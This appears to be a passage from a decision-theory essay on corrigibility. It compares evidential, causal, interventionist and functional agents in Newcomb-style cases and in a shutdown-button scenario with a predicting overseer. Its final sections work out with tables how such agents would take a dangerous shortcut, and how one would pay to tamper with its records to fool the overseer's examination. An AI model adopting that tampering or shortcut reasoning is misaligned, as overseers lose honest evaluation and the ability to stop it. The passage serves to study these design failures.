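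- Conditioning on an intervention can bring back a false correlation. Suppose an agent is evenly split between two hypotheses. Under one, the intervention and some outcome each have a 0.9 chance of happening. Under the other, each has a 0.1 chance. They are independent under both hypotheses, yet learning of the intervention raises the outcome's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

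Schwarz concludes that causal decision theorists should use Lewis's dependency hypotheses and do without interventions.

Even if Stern's defence succeeds, it doesn't cover the button press, which the humans choose. Taylor's die is more like the muscle fluctuations, because nobody controls it. The designers have the agent plan for the die because they like the resulting behaviour, so the intervention has to be judged by that behaviour, including the losing bets.

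Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman* suggests another justification for CDT. An ideal agent that could take into account everything that went into its decision would learn nothing new from the decision itself, and EDT and CDT would agree. Real agents can't see all of this, so CDT cuts the links that wouldn't matter if they could. In Demski's example, half of all robots enjoy smoking, and a hunter destroys those robots whether or not they smoke. Robots can only learn which kind they are from their own actions. EDT robots that enjoy smoking rarely smoke, because smoking would be evidence that the hunter will destroy them. Abstaining doesn't protect them, so CDT robots that enjoy smoking do smoke.

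This reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion for the button. The agent doesn't have access to everything that goes into the humans' decision, so it can learn something from a press that it couldn't have worked out for itself.

### A crystal ball and a broken door

Some interventionist theories go further and model an intervention on an event that the agent doesn't choose. In 2016, Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* extended Meek and Glymour's approach to "exotic" situations, such as those involving crystal balls or time travellers, in which an agent has evidence about the result of its choice before choosing. Hitchcock's agent treats its own act as an intervention and then conditions on that evidence.

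Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* uses an example from Nevin Climenhaga to show that this can still lead an agent to manage the news. A burglar will pick one of the 1,000 houses in your neighbourhood at random, break down the door if it is still standing, and steal everything. Your infallible crystal ball shows your front door lying on the ground tomorrow. This is strong evidence that the burglar will pick your house, unless you kick the door down yourself. If you do, your kick explains the picture, and the probability of a burglary drops back to 1 in 1,000. Hitchcock's agent therefore has a reason to kick down its own door, although this has no effect on which house the burglar picks.

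The agent with the coin and the arm makes the same mistake when it builds the arm. Stern's solution also resembles the shutdown designs. You plan under do(door broken), as if an outside force had broken the door, instead of conditioning on the door being broken. The probability of a burglary is then 1 in 1,000 whether or not you kick the door, so you don't kick it.

This has the same drawback, because the intervention that removes a bad reason for kicking the door also removes a good reason for buying insurance. Suppose an insurer offers you a policy that costs $10 and pays $1,000 if you are burgled. If you leave the door alone, the crystal ball has made a burglary almost certain, so the policy is worth about $990. But under do(door broken), it is worth 0.001 × 1,000 − 10 = −$9, so you would refuse it if you used the same rule to decide about insurance.

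### Giving each decision rule its own node

MacDermott and colleagues compare decision theories with mechanised causal graphs, which they take from earlier work by Kenton and colleagues and by Hammond and colleagues. In these graphs, each variable has an extra parent that determines how the variable depends on its other causes. For a decision, the extra parent is the agent's decision rule. The important arrows in Newcomb's problem are:

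*decision rule → choice of boxes → payoff*

*decision rule → prediction → payoff*

An EDT agent conditions on its choice. The choice is evidence about its decision rule, which is evidence about the prediction, so the agent takes one box. A CDT agent intervenes on its choice, which cuts the arrow from the rule to the choice. The choice is then not evidence about the prediction, so the agent takes both boxes.

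Functional decision theory is a more recent alternative, in which the agent intervenes on the decision rule. Changing the rule changes both the choice and the prediction, so this agent takes one box. The agent needs to know what would follow if every copy of its decision procedure behaved differently, and MacDermott and colleagues point out that there is not yet a formal account of how to learn this from observation or experiment.

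The theories also disagree when both boxes are transparent. If the predictor fills the second box only when she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 after seeing the million, an EDT agent that sees the million takes both boxes. It already knows what they contain, so its choice gives it no further evidence about them. The functional agent chooses its rule without taking into account what it has seen, and leaves the $1,000.

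### An overseer who predicts misconduct

A shutdown button can create a version of Newcomb's problem if the overseer presses it because of what she expects the agent to do. Suppose she examines the agent on Monday and predicts whether it will take a dangerous shortcut on Tuesday. If she thinks it will, she sets the button to go down on Wednesday. She is right 90% of the time, and the agent can't see what she has done. The graph has the same shape as before:

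*decision rule → shortcut or no shortcut*

*decision rule → prediction → press*

Suppose that under U_N the shortcut is worth 1 and running from Wednesday onwards is worth 10. The EDT and CDT agents below care only about U_N, under which a shutdown is worth 0. The third agent plans under do(unpressed) and do(pressed). Its U_S is the same with or without the shortcut, so the table omits U_S. The CDT agent assigns probability p to the button staying up.

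| | No shortcut | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | **0.9 × 10 = 9** | 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 |
| CDT | 10p | **10p + 1** |
| Intervening on the press | 10 | **11** |

The last two agents both take the shortcut, but they cut different arrows. The CDT agent cuts the arrow from its decision rule to its conduct, so it doesn't treat its conduct as evidence about the prediction. The agent that intervenes on the press cuts the arrow from the prediction to the press. It may know that the overseer has predicted the shortcut, but it plans as if her prediction had no effect on the press. It would therefore take the shortcut even if it followed EDT in its own choices.

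Making the overseer stricter or more accurate wouldn't help. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) draws an arrow from another variable's rule to an agent's decision rule only if the agent's best rule depends on that other rule. With the button press fixed by intervention, the agent's best rule is the same however the overseer decides, so there is no arrow from her rule to the agent's.

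The CDT agent and the agent that intervenes on the press differ before the examination. Suppose that on Sunday the agent can tamper with its records so that the overseer is certain to predict good conduct. After tampering, all three agents would take the shortcut, because their conduct would no longer be evidence about the prediction. Each would get 11 minus whatever it lost by tampering.

| | Expects without tampering | Most it would pay to tamper |
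|---|---|---|
| EDT | 9 | 2 |
| CDT | 2 | 9 |
| Intervening on the press | 11 | 0 |

The CDT agent has the most to gain, because it foresees that it will take the shortcut and that the overseer will probably predict this. It would also accept a loss of up to 7 in expected utility for a device that stopped it from taking the shortcut, since good conduct would raise its expected utility from 2 to 9. The agent that intervenes on the press wouldn't accept a loss for either. The overseer gets an honest examination, but the examination gives the agent no reason to behave well.

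The agents also bet differently. On Tuesday, a bookmaker sells a ticket that costs 1 and pays 3 if the button stays up. The EDT agent isn't going to take the shortcut, so it values the ticket at 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7 and buys it. The CDT agent knows it will take the shortcut, so it values the ticket at 0.1 × 3 − 1 = −0.7 and refuses. Both agents value the ticket correctly. The third agent gives the pressed and unpressed cases equal weight. If it values money in both, the ticket seems to be worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so it buys the ticket and loses 0.7 on average.

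An overseer who expects a dangerous shortcut would more likely press the button at once. An agent that is still running on Tuesday knows that she hasn't pressed it, just as a person in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes knows what is inside them. The EDT agent no longer has a reason to avoid the shortcut, so all three agents compare 10 with 11 and take it. The overseer, who predicts correctly 90% of the time, will have shut down most such agents on Monday.

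A functional agent would still avoid the shortcut. It compares the expected values of whole rules before the examination. A rule against the shortcut is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the overseer will probably leave the agent running, and a rule in favour of it is worth 0.1 × 11 = 1.1. But if the designers make this agent intervene on the press as well, its rule no longer affects whether it keeps running. Under do(unpressed), the two rules are worth 10 and 11, so it takes the shortcut like the others.
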